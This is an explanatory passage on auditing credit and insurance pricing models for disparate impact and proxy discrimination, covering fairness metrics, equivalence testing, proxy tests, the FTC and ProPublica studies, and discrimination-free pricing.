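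## Testing outcomes for unequal effects

Once an auditor knows or has estimated each person's group, they can test for disparate impact by comparing the model's outcomes, such as approvals, scores and prices, across groups. The auditor does not need to know how the model works. But auditors use several measures of disparate impact, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

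### Approval rates and the four-fifths rule

The usual measure for yes-or-no decisions is the adverse impact ratio:

adverse impact ratio = approval rate of one group ÷ approval rate of the comparison group

Suppose the lender in the two-district example approves 50% of applicants in the low-income district and 80% in the high-income one, whatever their group. It then approves 1,900 of the 3,500 members of group A (54.3%) and 4,600 of the 6,500 members of group B (70.8%), so group A's approval rate is 0.77 times group B's.

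The four-fifths rule compares a group's selection rate with that of the group selected at the highest rate. It comes from hiring guidelines that the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces the law against job discrimination, adopted jointly with three other federal bodies. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, which the employer can answer by showing that its selection method is valid. They may also act on a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger one based on small numbers. For example, an employer that hires 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 7 of 10 from another has a ratio of 0.71, but one more hire from the first group would raise it to 0.86.

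Under the guidelines' "bottom line" provision, the agencies also usually do not examine the parts of a selection process if the whole process passes. A lender tested this way could keep a location variable that harms one group, as long as other variables offset the harm in the overall result.

The guidelines cover employment, not credit. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) notes that the Supreme Court has never said how to demonstrate an unequal effect in lending, which helps to explain why people borrow the ratio from employment cases. The rule may soon lose its official standing in employment too. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers towards decisions based on race (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). According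 to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretation of the guidelines, but this would leave the employment statute's own disparate-impact test in place. The proposal has gone to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*).

One weakness of the ratio is that it depends heavily on the share of applicants the lender approves. A lender that approves 98% of one group and 90% of another has a high ratio of 0.92, yet it refuses the second group five times as often. A lender that approves 6% and 4% has a ratio of 0.67, although the rates differ by only two percentage points. New York's insurance regulator has proposed several measures, including one based on the odds of refusal, according to *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*. In the two-district example, group A's odds of refusal are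 about twice group B's.

### Scores and prices

An auditor can also compare scores before the lender applies a threshold, using the standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average score of A − average score of B) ÷ standard deviation of scores

The lender's default scores are 12.4% in the low-income district and 4.4% in the high-income one. They average 11.3% for group A and 6.9% for group B, a gap of 4.4 points. Dividing that gap by the standard deviation across all applicants, 4 points, gives a standardised difference of 1.1. Social scientists often call anything above 0.8 large. Some analysts divide by the standard deviation within the groups instead, which would give 1.3.

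This measure does not change with the approval threshold, whereas the adverse impact ratio can change a lot. If the lender kept the same scores but approved only the high-income district, the ratio would fall from 0.77 to 0.21. However, a difference in scores harms people only if it changes a decision or a price.

For prices, the simplest measure is the difference between the two groups' averages:

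price gap = average price for A − average price for B

If an insurer charges $600 in the low-income district and $400 in the high-income one, group A pays about $571 on average and group B about $462. Group A therefore pays almost $110, or 24%, more. The insurer would probably reply that claims cost more in the low-income district, but none of these measures can test whether they do.

### Holding legitimate factors fixed

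Conditional demographic parity is meant to deal with this objection. It compares people only with others who have the same legitimate factors, the variables the auditor accepts as proper grounds for a difference:

E[P | X, A] = E[P | X, B]

Here E means "average", P is the price or decision, and X stands for the legitimate factors. The strict form of the criterion requires the whole distribution of prices to match, but auditors usually compare averages. They can estimate the gap with a regression:

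P = μ + β·g + γ·X + error

As before, g is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, so β is the average gap between them with X held fixed. The regression fits the same gap everywhere, so it can miss a lender that favours group A in one district and disadvantages it equally in another.

The result depends on which variables X includes. Suppose the auditor also knows whether each applicant has a low or a high income. In group A, 2,600 of the 2,800 low earners and 400 of the 700 high earners live in the low-income district. In group B, 1,200 of the 1,500 low earners and 800 of the 5,000 high earners live there.

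| Applicants compared | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 54.3% | 70.8% | 0.77 |
| Low earners | 52.1% | 56.0% | 0.93 |
| High earners | 62.9% | 75.2% | 0.84 |
| Low-income district | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| High-income district | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

The same decisions about the same applicants can pass or fail, depending on which controls the auditor accepts. With no controls, the lender fails the four-fifths rule. If the auditor accepts applicants' own income as a legitimate control, the lender passes, though a gap remains in both income bands. If the auditor accepts the district as a control, the gap disappears.

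The lender decides by district, so two people in the same district always have the same chance of approval, and controlling for district hides its effect. More generally, any model that does not take group as an input gives the same output to people with the same inputs, so an auditor who controls for all the inputs will always find no gap between the groups. Even a lender that refused everyone in the low-income district to keep out group A would pass this test.

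Leaving out controls has the opposite problem: the auditor may blame the lender for differences in risk. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, call this error omitted-variable bias and its opposite included-variable bias. Regulators have not always explained how to avoid these errors. New York's proposed guidance did not specify whether insurers should control for legitimate factors, so the firm being tested could choose.

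### The case for and against each control

The case for controlling for an applicant's own income and payment record is fairly strong, because both bear directly on repayment. Kumar and colleagues report that higher courts in the United States generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants. The argument against is that income may itself reflect discrimination by employers, and controlling for it treats that discrimination as no concern of the lender's. The control is still useful for testing a location variable. The remaining gap in the table exists because members of group A more often live in the low-income district than members of group B with similar incomes. Reardon and colleagues found a similar pattern among Black and white Americans.

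Neighbourhood income is harder to defend as a control. It may carry some information about savings, but an auditor who controls for it can no longer detect its other effects. It would be better to control for savings themselves, perhaps using a sample of applicants who supply bank statements.

The same approach works for other facts about place. An auditor could control for theft claims per car instead of postcode when testing car insurance, and for delivery costs in dollars instead of remoteness class when testing a retailer. Controlling for an insurer's own expected claims costs is riskier, because those estimates may already include the proxy effect.

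A control can be reasonable in a test for one protected attribute but not for another. Household size, for example, is a sensible control in a test for ethnic differences, because the number of people who depend on an applicant's income affects what the applicant can repay. But controlling for it in a test for discrimination against families with children would hide most of the effect that the test is meant to measure.

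Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for each person's estimated risk. The auditor estimates this risk, measures the gap between groups at equal risk, and then checks how much an unmeasured factor could change the result. When they applied the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City, they found that the usual tests for discrimination could be misleading. In their method, a variable counts only as far as it predicts the outcome, so nobody has to argue over which variables are legitimate.

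In the two-district example, though, the result depends on how the auditor estimates risk. An estimate based on the district alone amounts to controlling for the district, so the gap is zero. If the auditor uses the actual default rates for each group in each district, approvals fit this equation exactly:

approval rate = 100% − 5 × risk + 20 points for members of group A

At equal risk, the lender now appears to favour group A by 20 points, because within each district group A defaults more often but has the same approval rate. This is partly because the example is small and no members of the two groups have the same risk. Even so, an auditor could report that the lender disadvantages group A, treats both groups equally or favours group A, depending on which factors the audit controls for. Any bias in the default records will also carry over into the estimated risks.

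### Equal outcomes, equal error rates and calibration

Researchers in machine learning have proposed many definitions of a fair model, and three of them are especially relevant here:

- Equal outcomes means that the lender approves the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates means that the lender approves the same share of good payers in each group, and the same share of defaulters.
- Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in each group. If the only score is "approve" or "refuse", approved applicants must repay equally often in both groups, and so must refused ones if they were given loans.

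These cannot all hold if the groups repay at different rates. Let r be the share of a group that would repay, t the share of good payers whom the lender approves, and f the share of defaulters whom it approves. Then:

approval rate = f + r × (t − f)

share of approved applicants who repay = r × t ÷ approval rate

In the example, 86.9% of group A and 94.2% of group B would repay. Suppose a new model has equal error rates, approving 80% of good payers and 30% of defaulters in each group. It approves 73.4% of group A and 77.1% of group B, so outcomes are unequal. Among the people it approves, 5.4% of group A and 2.3% of group B default, so it is not calibrated either. To equalise approval rates, the lender would have to be more lenient with group A or stricter with group B. To equalise default rates among approved applicants, it would have to do the reverse. Either change would make the error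 rates unequal.

Other numbers would not remove this conflict. If t and f are the same for both groups but r differs, the first formula gives equal approval rates only when t equals f, so that the model does not distinguish good payers from defaulters. Equal approval rates also conflict with calibration. If both groups had the same approval rate, the same repayment rate among approved applicants and the same repayment rate among refused applicants, their overall repayment rates would also have to be equal. A model that predicts perfectly can satisfy both equal error rates and calibration, but approval rates would still differ.

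The adverse impact ratio tests for equal outcomes. Comparing qualified applicants is closer to testing one of the two requirements of equal error rates, that the lender approve the same share of good payers in each group. This comparison still shows the effect of the district. If the original lender's approvals within each district are unrelated to who would repay, it approves 54.5% of good payers in group A and 71.2% in group B, and the ratio is still 0.77. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the auditor has to estimate this.

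Meursault and colleagues measured this kind of gap by neighbourhood income. With one approval threshold for everyone, their models were about 6 percentage points less likely to classify good payers as creditworthy if they lived in low- or moderate-income tracts than if they lived elsewhere. Setting a separate threshold for these tracts greatly reduced the gap, but it also meant approving more people who later defaulted.

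According to Kumar and colleagues, calibration fits disparate-impact law least well because the law concerns how outcomes are distributed, while calibration concerns accuracy. Testing for calibration can also encourage lenders to use proxies. The original lender's score of 12.4% corresponds to an actual default rate of 14% for group A and 10% for group B. The lender could correct this by finding a variable that distinguishes the two groups within the district, which a test for proxies is meant to discourage.

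### Why a significance test cannot show that a model is fair

Auditors usually work with a sample, so they need to know whether a gap could be due to chance. In a standard significance test, they start by assuming that there is no gap, and reject that assumption only if the data would be very unlikely under it. If they don't reject it, there may be no gap, or the sample may be too small to detect one.

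Suppose an auditor of the two-district lender samples 50 members of each group and finds approval rates of 54% and 70%, close to the true ones. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −3 to 35 percentage points. It includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant, and a careless auditor might clear a lender whose true ratio of approval rates is 0.77. With a million people in each group, a gap of half a percentage point would be highly significant, but few people would call the lender unfair because of it.

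Colorado's draft rule for life insurers protects large insurers from failing over trivial gaps. The insurer first tests whether any racial or ethnic gap is statistically significant at the 5% level. If one is, the insurer still passes as long as the gap is below 5 percentage points for approval rates or 5% of the average premium for prices. But an insurer with little data can pass at the first step whatever its true gap, so it has little reason to collect more.

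### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test reverses the usual starting assumption by presuming that the gap is at least as large as some tolerance. The firm passes only if the data show that it is smaller. Drug regulators use this test to check that two versions of a medicine act in nearly the same way, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* adapts it to audits.

The auditor sets the tolerance before looking at the data, then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. This corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the tolerance. The firm passes if the whole interval lies inside the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information".

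The table shows three imaginary insurers with an average premium of $500 and a tolerance of 5%, or $25 in either direction.

| Insurer | Estimated gap | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalence verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $8 | $2 to $14 | Yes | Pass |
| Second | $40 | $31 to $49 | Yes | Fail |
| Third | $15 | −$10 to $40 | No | Insufficient information |

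A significance test would flag the first insurer and clear the third. The equivalence test passes the first, because its gap is almost certainly small, but is inconclusive for the third, which needs more data. If the third insurer's interval came from 400 quotes and its true gap is $15, it would need about 5,700 quotes for an 80% chance of passing. An insurer with a smaller gap would need far fewer.

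Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the firm, whereas in American disparate-impact cases the person complaining must first show the unequal effect. Putting the burden on the firm seems reasonable when it holds the data and controls the model. But a small insurer with a fair model may have too few customers to pass, and treating "insufficient information" as a failure would punish it for its size.

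Whether a model passes depends as much on the tolerance as on the test method. Under the four-fifths ratio, one group can pay up to 25% more than another, while Colorado's draft allows a gap of only 5%. Half of the 34 Illinois car insurers in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* met the four-fifths limit but failed the 5% limit. Neither limit is based on a calculation of how much a given price gap harms the people who pay more.

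A confidence interval also accounts only for sampling error. If the auditor estimated race from names and addresses and this method understates the gap, more records will narrow the interval around the wrong number, and a firm that should fail may pass.

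## Testing whether a variable acts as a proxy

An auditor who finds an unequal outcome still does not know which variable caused it, or whether that variable stands in for the protected attribute or only measures risk. The three main tests for this are trying to predict people's group from the variable, seeing whether the variable's weight changes when group is added to the model, and checking whether the variable still predicts group among equally qualified people.

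### Predicting the group from the variable

In the simplest test, the auditor builds a classifier that predicts the protected attribute from one or more of the model's inputs. In the two-district example, the best classifier assigns everyone in the low-income district to group A and everyone else to group B. It is right for 7,500 of the 10,000 applicants, compared with 6,500 if the auditor guesses B for everyone.

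The auditor does not need access to the lender's model, and can test all the inputs together to find weak proxies that predict a consumer's group only in combination. But the result would be the same if the lender gave the district no weight, or if groups A and B defaulted equally often within each district. The test is therefore best used as a screen to decide which variables to examine further.

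### The coefficient shift

Pope and Sydnor proposed a test that measures how much of a variable's weight comes from its correlation with the protected attribute. The auditor fits the same regression twice, first without the attribute and then with it:

outcome = μ + φ·W + γ·X + error

outcome = μ′ + φ′·W + κ·g + γ′·X + error

W is the suspected proxy, X stands for the legitimate factors and g for membership of group A. The relative shift is the shift, φ − φ′, divided by φ. In the earlier example, the district's weight falls from 8 points to 6, a relative shift of 25%.

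The outcome in these equations should be what the lender is trying to predict, such as default. An auditor who uses the lender's scores instead can miss the proxy completely. The lender's scores depend only on the district, so the district keeps its weight of 8 points when the auditor adds group.

Colorado's draft rule for life insurers has this problem because it applies the test to approvals and premiums. If an insurer's premium is a weighted sum of the variables in the regression, the test will show no shift, even if those variables are strong proxies for race. The draft also treats any shift in a non-traditional variable as a sign of possible unfair discrimination, without setting a minimum size.

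The test also needs good data on group membership. Random mislabelling leaves too much weight on the district, so the shift looks smaller than it is. BIFSG's errors depend on people's addresses, so they could distort a test of a location variable in either direction.

### The input accountability test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, use "target" to mean the quality that the firm may legitimately look for. They want to stop models from penalising members of protected groups who have as much of this quality as anyone else. In their test, the auditor first removes the part of the variable that the target explains. The variable fails if what remains still predicts group membership.

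Suppose the lender uses the district to estimate applicants' incomes, so income is the target. Among low earners in the example, 93% of group A and 80% of group B live in the low-income district. Among high earners, the figures are 57% and 16%. The district still strongly predicts group among applicants at the same income level, so it fails the test.

The auditor needs data on the target to run this test, but the lender may not have it. A lender that knew every applicant's income would have less reason to use the district. One solution is to verify the incomes of a sample of applicants.

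The result also depends heavily on the choice of target. If the auditor uses actual repayment as the target, the district fails by a wide margin, because among applicants who repaid, 85% of group A and 29% of group B live in the low-income district. But repayment depends partly on luck, so even a perfect measure of risk could fail this version of the test if it correlated with group. In the earlier flood insurance example, a house's height above the river determines its expected flood damage, so height passes if the target is expected damage, but it could fail if the target is last year's actual damage.

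| Test | District in the lender's model | Height above the river in the flood insurer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the group | Reveals group | Reveals group |
| Coefficient shift | 25% | Close to zero |
| Input accountability | Fails, with income as the target | Passes, with expected damage as the target |

The input accountability test does not measure how much a variable affects anyone's score, so a variable with a tiny weight can fail as easily as one that decides most applications. With enough data, most variables will probably show some remaining link to group membership, and a firm that dropped every variable with a statistically significant link might have few left. In credit scoring, however, Bartlett and colleagues report that applying the test lowered a standard measure of the model's fit only slightly, from 0.108 to 0.1054.

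### The Federal Trade Commission's study of insurance scores

In the 1990s, American car insurers began using credit records to predict claims. In 2003 Congress ordered a study of whether the resulting scores acted as proxies for race, ethnicity or income. The Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) is an early official use of the coefficient-shift test. The data came from 2000 and 2001 and covered five insurers with 27% of the market, according to the trade news site insideARM. The FTC took race and ethnicity mainly from Social Security records. It had no data on policyholders' own incomes, so it used the median income of their census tracts.

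Scores differed greatly by race. About 26% of African Americans were in the lowest tenth of scores and 3% in the highest. The median African American score was at the 23rd percentile, and adjusting for age, gender and neighbourhood income raised it only to the 27th.

The FTC first checked whether scores predicted claims within each racial and ethnic group. They did, so scores could not be working only as a proxy for race or ethnicity. It then checked whether claims costs differed between groups after allowing for other risk factors, because scores could act as a proxy only if costs differed. On collision cover, insurers paid out 43% more for African Americans and 33% more for Hispanics than for non-Hispanic whites. The FTC found no such pattern for property damage liability, where scores had no proxy effect.

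The FTC fitted its models with and without controls for race, ethnicity and neighbourhood income. The table shows the expected claims cost of people in the lowest tenth of scores divided by that of people in the highest tenth.

| Type of cover | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury liability | 2.20 | 2.10 |
| Collision | 2.03 | 1.93 |
| Comprehensive | 1.95 | 1.74 |

The largest shift was for comprehensive cover, which includes theft. The FTC advised caution about this result because its measure of local risk came from accident claims and was a poor guide to theft. Race and neighbourhood income may have reflected differences in local theft rates that the model did not include. A protected attribute can itself be a proxy for a missing variable, in which case the shift overstates how far the score acts as a proxy for that attribute.

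Using scores raised predicted claims costs by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics. With the controls, the increases were 8.9% and 3.5%. The FTC attributed the differences of 1.1 and 0.7 percentage points to scores acting as a proxy, and concluded that this effect was small.

The results for neighbourhood income were weaker. Claims costs were similar in poor and rich neighbourhoods, except that comprehensive claims cost 16% more in low-income ones, so there was little difference between neighbourhoods for scores to reflect. But the study used tract incomes, so it can't rule out that scores acted as a proxy for policyholders' own poverty.

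One of the five commissioners, Pamela Jones Harbour, dissented because she distrusted the data. Consumer and civil rights groups objected to the FTC's emphasis, and a lawyer quoted by the Consumer Federation of America (2007) said the FTC had played down its own findings about racial impact. This criticism is compatible with the FTC's conclusion. The proxy effect was small, but African Americans' predicted costs still rose by 8.9% for reasons the coefficient-shift test is not designed to evaluate.

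### The Federal Reserve's study of credit scores

In 2010 Federal Reserve economists published a similar study of credit scoring. They had credit records for about 300,000 people, with 312 variables for each person, and matched most of the records to Social Security data on race, sex and age. Their model used the June 2003 records to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on a payment by the end of 2004.

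They first checked how strongly each variable correlated with these characteristics. Few correlations with race exceeded 0.05, although those for some measures of past payment problems came close to 0.1 for Black borrowers. Correlations with age were as high as 0.4.

The economists then re-estimated the model's weights so that race could not help the prediction, either by controlling for race or by using data on a single racial group. In a sample of only white borrowers, a variable that works only by separating Black from white borrowers has no predictive power. They also rebuilt the whole model under these conditions, including the choice of variables. This can catch a problem that the ordinary shift test misses, since a variable might be in the model only because it reveals race.

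Neither method produced much evidence of a proxy effect by race, ethnicity or sex. The economists did find an effect by age, which they traced to the average age of a person's credit accounts. When they removed the influence of age, older people's scores rose and younger people's fell. The account-age variable also seemed to lower the scores of recent immigrants, whose credit histories are often short whatever their age.

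The study suggests that payment histories and similar variables were not mainly proxies for race. Its data did not include addresses, so it did not test neighbourhood income or remoteness.

### Car insurance in Illinois

Illinois has had a long dispute over the role of place in car insurance. In 2017 ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports compared the prices of 34 insurers across the state's zip codes. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* explains that the reporters used quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. They compared her liability premium in each zip code with the average amount that all insurers there paid out per insured car from 2012 to 2014.

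One analysis fitted separate price curves for zip codes where most residents belonged to minorities and for the rest, then compared predicted prices where losses were similar. In the riskier zip codes, 33 of the 34 insurers charged at least 10% more in minority areas than in white ones, and the other charged 9% more.

ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compares two zip codes in Chicago. Insurers paid out about $172 per car each year in a mainly minority zip code that includes East Garfield Park, and $216 in a largely white one in Lake View. But one Geico company quoted the same teacher $409 in the first zip code and $338 in the second.

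The gaps were usually smaller within Chicago than across the state. A 1972 law requires each insurer to charge the same price for bodily injury cover throughout the city, so only the property damage part of the liability premium can vary. Eight companies still charged at least 10% more in the city's riskier minority zip codes than in similarly risky white ones.

### The objection about loss data

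James Lynch (2017), chief actuary of the industry-backed Insurance Information Institute, objected that ProPublica had compared the losses of all drivers in a zip code with the premium of a single person.

This is a serious objection. Suppose insurers pay out an average of $180 per car in each of two zip codes. One has careful drivers and heavy traffic, and the other has many inexperienced drivers and quiet roads. The teacher is more likely to have an accident in the first, so an insurer has good reason to charge her more there even though the averages match. Differences in cover cause a similar problem. The Illinois figures don't adjust for how much cover people bought, so losses may look high in prosperous areas partly because people there buy more.

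Critics also complained that the study used only one type of driver, according to Insurance Journal's *ProPublica Report Alleges Auto Insurers Overcharge Minorities* (2017). This objection is less persuasive, because using the same driver everywhere keeps the driver's age and record from affecting the comparison. ProPublica also repeated the analysis for 44 types of driver and got similar results.

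The insurance regulators of California and Illinois also criticised the method. California's regulator pointed out that one insurer's losses in a zip code can differ greatly from the industry average. ProPublica replied that such differences were unlikely to produce higher prices in minority areas so consistently. It also found one filing in which the insurer Nationwide disclosed its own losses in California. When ProPublica used these instead of the state's figures, the estimated gap for a Nationwide subsidiary rose from 14% to 21%. This answers the regulator well for one company, but it doesn't answer Lynch, because Nationwide's losses are also averages over everyone it insures in a zip code.

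*Rating Automobile Insurance* (Lynch, 2021), a later industry presentation to state legislators, gives figures of 55.0% for minority neighbourhoods and 53.8% for others in Chicago, and 57.2% and 58.5% in the rest of Illinois. These appear to be the share of premiums that insurers paid out in claims. If so, minority neighbourhoods outside Chicago got slightly less back in claims for each dollar of premium, but the difference was far smaller than ProPublica's price gaps. The Federal Trade Commission's older data favour the industry more strongly, since claims came to 80% of premiums for African Americans and 62% for non-Hispanic whites. These totals do not show whether equally careful drivers pay the same, because an insurer could overcharge careful drivers in a neighbourhood and undercharge risky ones, and the total would still look fair.

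### Why ordinary standard errors fail

Fei Huang and Giles Hooker reanalysed the Illinois quotes in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (May 2026). They argue that auditors often calculate the uncertainty of such results incorrectly.

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the auditor repeated the study with new samples. The ordinary formula for a regression assumes that each outcome includes random noise that is equally large for everyone and unrelated to the other variables. A price quote has no such noise, because the teacher gets the same price if she enters the same details twice. A regression fails to match a quote exactly because the auditor's equation is simpler than the insurer's formula, and these mismatches may well be larger in some kinds of neighbourhood than in others.

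Suppose an auditor compares average quotes in 819 white zip codes and 104 minority ones, the counts in the Illinois data, and that quotes have a standard deviation of $20 among the white zip codes and $60 among the minority ones. The correct standard error for the gap between the averages is about $5.90, mostly because the smaller group varies so much. The ordinary formula, which assumes both groups vary equally, gives about $2.90. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the ordinary formula would give about $5.90 and the correct figure would be about $2.90.

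Huang and Hooker instead use a "sandwich" estimator, which accounts for the size of the mismatch for each observation. For the racial price gap in Illinois, the corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones. Since some were smaller and others larger, an auditor cannot fix the problem by slightly widening every margin of error.

The coefficient-shift test raises another problem, because it compares two estimates from the same quotes. If an unusual sample makes the first estimate too high, it will probably do the same to the second, and much of the error cancels out when the auditor subtracts one from the other:

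variance of the shift = variance of φ + variance of φ′ − 2 × covariance of φ and φ′

Huang and Hooker say that standard practice leaves out the last term, as if the two estimates came from separate samples. For one Metropolitan company, including it cut the standard error from 0.0245 to 0.0021, so a 12.5% shift that had looked like chance became highly significant.

This second problem is not specific to prices, since any two regressions fitted to the same data are likely to give related estimates. The FTC had already dealt with it in 2007 by repeatedly drawing new samples from its records and recalculating the difference between its two models each time, which automatically accounts for the covariance.

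### Results for the 34 insurers

The average liability premium in the data was $482 in minority zip codes and $356 in white ones, a difference of about 35%, while average losses differed by only 12%. Huang and Hooker first tested conditional demographic parity, with average losses and location in Chicago as the legitimate factors. All 34 insurers failed this test. Their premiums were between $34 and $158 a year higher in minority zip codes than in white zip codes with comparable losses. These gaps were large enough to detect with either standard error formula.

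Huang and Hooker then used the shift test to see whether average losses acted as a proxy for an area's minority share. No insurer had a significant shift with the usual formula, but all 34 did with the corrected one. They flagged an insurer only if its shift was also larger than 10%. Their list contains 16 companies, although the paper gives the number as 17 in two places.

They chose the 10% threshold themselves, and the count depends heavily on it. A 9% threshold would have flagged at least 22 insurers, and a 12% threshold would have flagged only six. Statistical significance is also less informative than usual, because the data cover much of the state and it is unclear what larger population they are a sample of.

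The shift is hard to interpret in any case. Huang and Hooker used premiums as the outcome, so the test does not show whether the insurers' cost models rely on a proxy. The suspected proxy is the state's figure for average losses, which the insurers may not use. The shift does show that premiums follow local losses less closely than they seem to before one accounts for minority share. The test flagged USAA Casualty, which had a shift of 11.5% and a price gap of only $35, but not State Farm, which had a shift of 7.4% and a gap of $92. A regulator looking for overcharged customers would do better to start with the price gaps.

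These gaps also describe zip codes, not individual customers, and rest on quotes for one kind of driver. The loss figures are several years older than the 2017 premiums. The analysis has only two controls, so it could miss legitimate reasons for higher prices, and it does not resolve Lynch's objection about who drives in each area. There is good evidence that a careful driver usually paid more in minority areas than expected from local average losses, but much weaker evidence that the insurers overcharged her for the risk she posed.

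### Finding the variables responsible

An auditor with access to a firm's model can look for the variables behind an unequal outcome. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2026) developed a method for testing credit-scoring models that gives every applicant the same value of one variable, leaves the others unchanged and repeats the fairness test. If the model then passes, that variable probably caused the failure. In the two-district example, giving everyone the same district would make all the scores equal and remove the gap. But giving all applicants the same personal income could also remove a gap, so the method doesn't show whether the variable it identifies is a proxy.

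Because weak proxies can combine, Yeom and colleagues also search for combinations of a regression's weighted inputs that meet their definition of a proxy.

Lindholm and colleagues measure proxy discrimination in prices more directly. They estimate what each customer would be expected to cost as a member of each ethnic group. A price is free of proxy discrimination if it averages these costs using the same weights for everyone, so that nothing about the customer can affect the weights. Adding a fixed amount or making prices respond less to costs is also acceptable. They then compare the firm's price with the closest price that meets this standard:

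proxy discrimination = variance of the difference between the two prices ÷ variance of the firm's price

The result lies between 0 and 1. In the two-district example, any acceptable score has a gap of at most 6 points between the districts. The lender's gap is 8 points, 2 above that limit, so the measure is (2 ÷ 8)², or 0.0625. Small values can still matter because the measure squares the shift, which is 25% here.

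Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to data from a large motor insurer that recorded customers' ethnicity but did not use it in pricing. The data covered about 165,000 years of driving and five ethnic groups, whose names the researchers withheld. One group made about 36 claims per 100 years of cover, compared with 23 to 26 for the others. The measure was 0.00277 for claim rates predicted without using ethnicity. Its square root is about 0.05, which means the part of the predictions due to proxy discrimination varied about 5% as much as the predictions did.

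The effect was concentrated among young drivers in the group with the most claims. To find its source, the researchers calculated how much of the difference between the two prices each variable could explain by itself, and how much would disappear if they averaged that variable out. The two calculations ranked the variables differently, partly because many of the variables overlap. "Covariate 17" explained the most by itself. About 17% of the high-claims group had a particular value of it, compared with less than 2% of every other group. For some customers with that value, predictions were up to 0.06 claims a year too high, against a portfolio average of about 0.25. An auditor who looked only at the overall figure of 0.00277 could easily have missed these customers.

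## Removing, replacing or neutralising a proxy

A firm that finds a proxy in its model can drop the variable, replace it with better information, or neutralise it. Neutralising keeps the variable but removes the part of its weight that comes from the protected attribute. The table compares keeping, neutralising and dropping the district in the two-district example. "Typical error" is the root-mean-square difference between applicants' scores and the actual default rate for their group and district.

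| Treatment of the district | Score, low-income district | Score, high-income district | Average, A | Average, B | Gap (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 12.4% | 4.4% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Neutralise | 11.4% | 5.4% | 10.5% | 7.2% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| Drop | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 0 | 4.3 |

Dropping the district closes the gap, but the lender then gives the same score to people whose default rates range from 4% to 14%. Neutralising the district removes only a quarter of the gap but reduces accuracy only slightly.

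### The discrimination-free price

The neutralised scores come from a formula that Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*. The firm first fits a model that includes the protected attribute, then averages the attribute out:

price for x = sum over all groups d of μ(x, d) × P*(d)

Here μ(x, d) is the expected cost of someone with permitted characteristics x who belongs to group d. P*(d) is the weight given to that group, usually its share of all customers. Group A makes up 35% of applicants, so the scores are:

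- low-income district: 0.35 × 14% + 0.65 × 10% = 11.4%
- high-income district: 0.35 × 8% + 0.65 × 4% = 5.4%

Because the weights are the same in both districts, the scores no longer depend on inferring people's group from where they live.

The formula leaves the 6 points that the district would still have if the model included group membership. Since 86% of group A and 31% of group B live in the low-income district, those 6 points produce the remaining gap of 3.3 points between the groups. The method therefore removes proxy discrimination but not unequal outcomes, even if the groups live apart because of past discrimination. It also helps everyone in the low-income district equally, including the 2,000 members of group B.

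The adjustment can raise scores in poor areas. If group A lived mainly in the high-income district, its higher default rate would partly hide the difference between the districts, and neutralising would restore that difference. Lindholm and colleagues say their method does not try to correct historical or current injustices.

They illustrate the method with an invented health insurer whose female customers claim more and are also more likely to smoke. If the insurer ignores sex, it predicts 22.9 claims per 100 smokers and 17.6 per 100 non-smokers. Averaging out sex changes these to 20.0 and 18.4, so most of the apparent effect of smoking came from its correlation with sex. The new prices would cover only 110.77 of the 112 expected claims, because the effect of smoking differs between women and men. The insurer can remove the shortfall by raising women's weight in the average from 44.8% to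 48.3%. The two-district lender has no shortfall, because the group effect is the same in both districts.

Pope and Sydnor had already proposed essentially the same procedure. Using data from an American system for profiling unemployed workers, they found that it could remove proxy effects while preserving more accuracy than banning the contentious variables. Prince and Schwarcz also suggest that the law could require models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables.

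*Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference* (Lam, 2024) suggests a variant for lenders, in which the model is trained with race included and then scores every applicant as if they were white. In the two-district example, scoring everyone as a member of group B gives the districts scores of 10% and 4%. The 6-point difference is the same as before, but the lender would have to add 1.4 points to every score to predict total defaults correctly. The choice of reference group matters more when effects differ between groups. In the smoking example, the model would predict 2.7 more claims per 100 for smokers than for non-smokers if the insurer treated everyone as a woman, but only 0.7 more if it treated everyone as a man.

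### Data needed to neutralise a proxy

The firm needs data on group membership to fit the model, though it can then calculate a discrimination-free price without knowing a new customer's group. Lindholm and colleagues call incomplete data on attributes such as ethnicity one of the most critical problems in practice. Lam suggests estimating race with BISG where lenders have not recorded it. This is risky when the proxy is a location variable, because BISG estimates also depend on location. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) instead adapts the method to attributes that the insurer holds only in a privacy-protected form.

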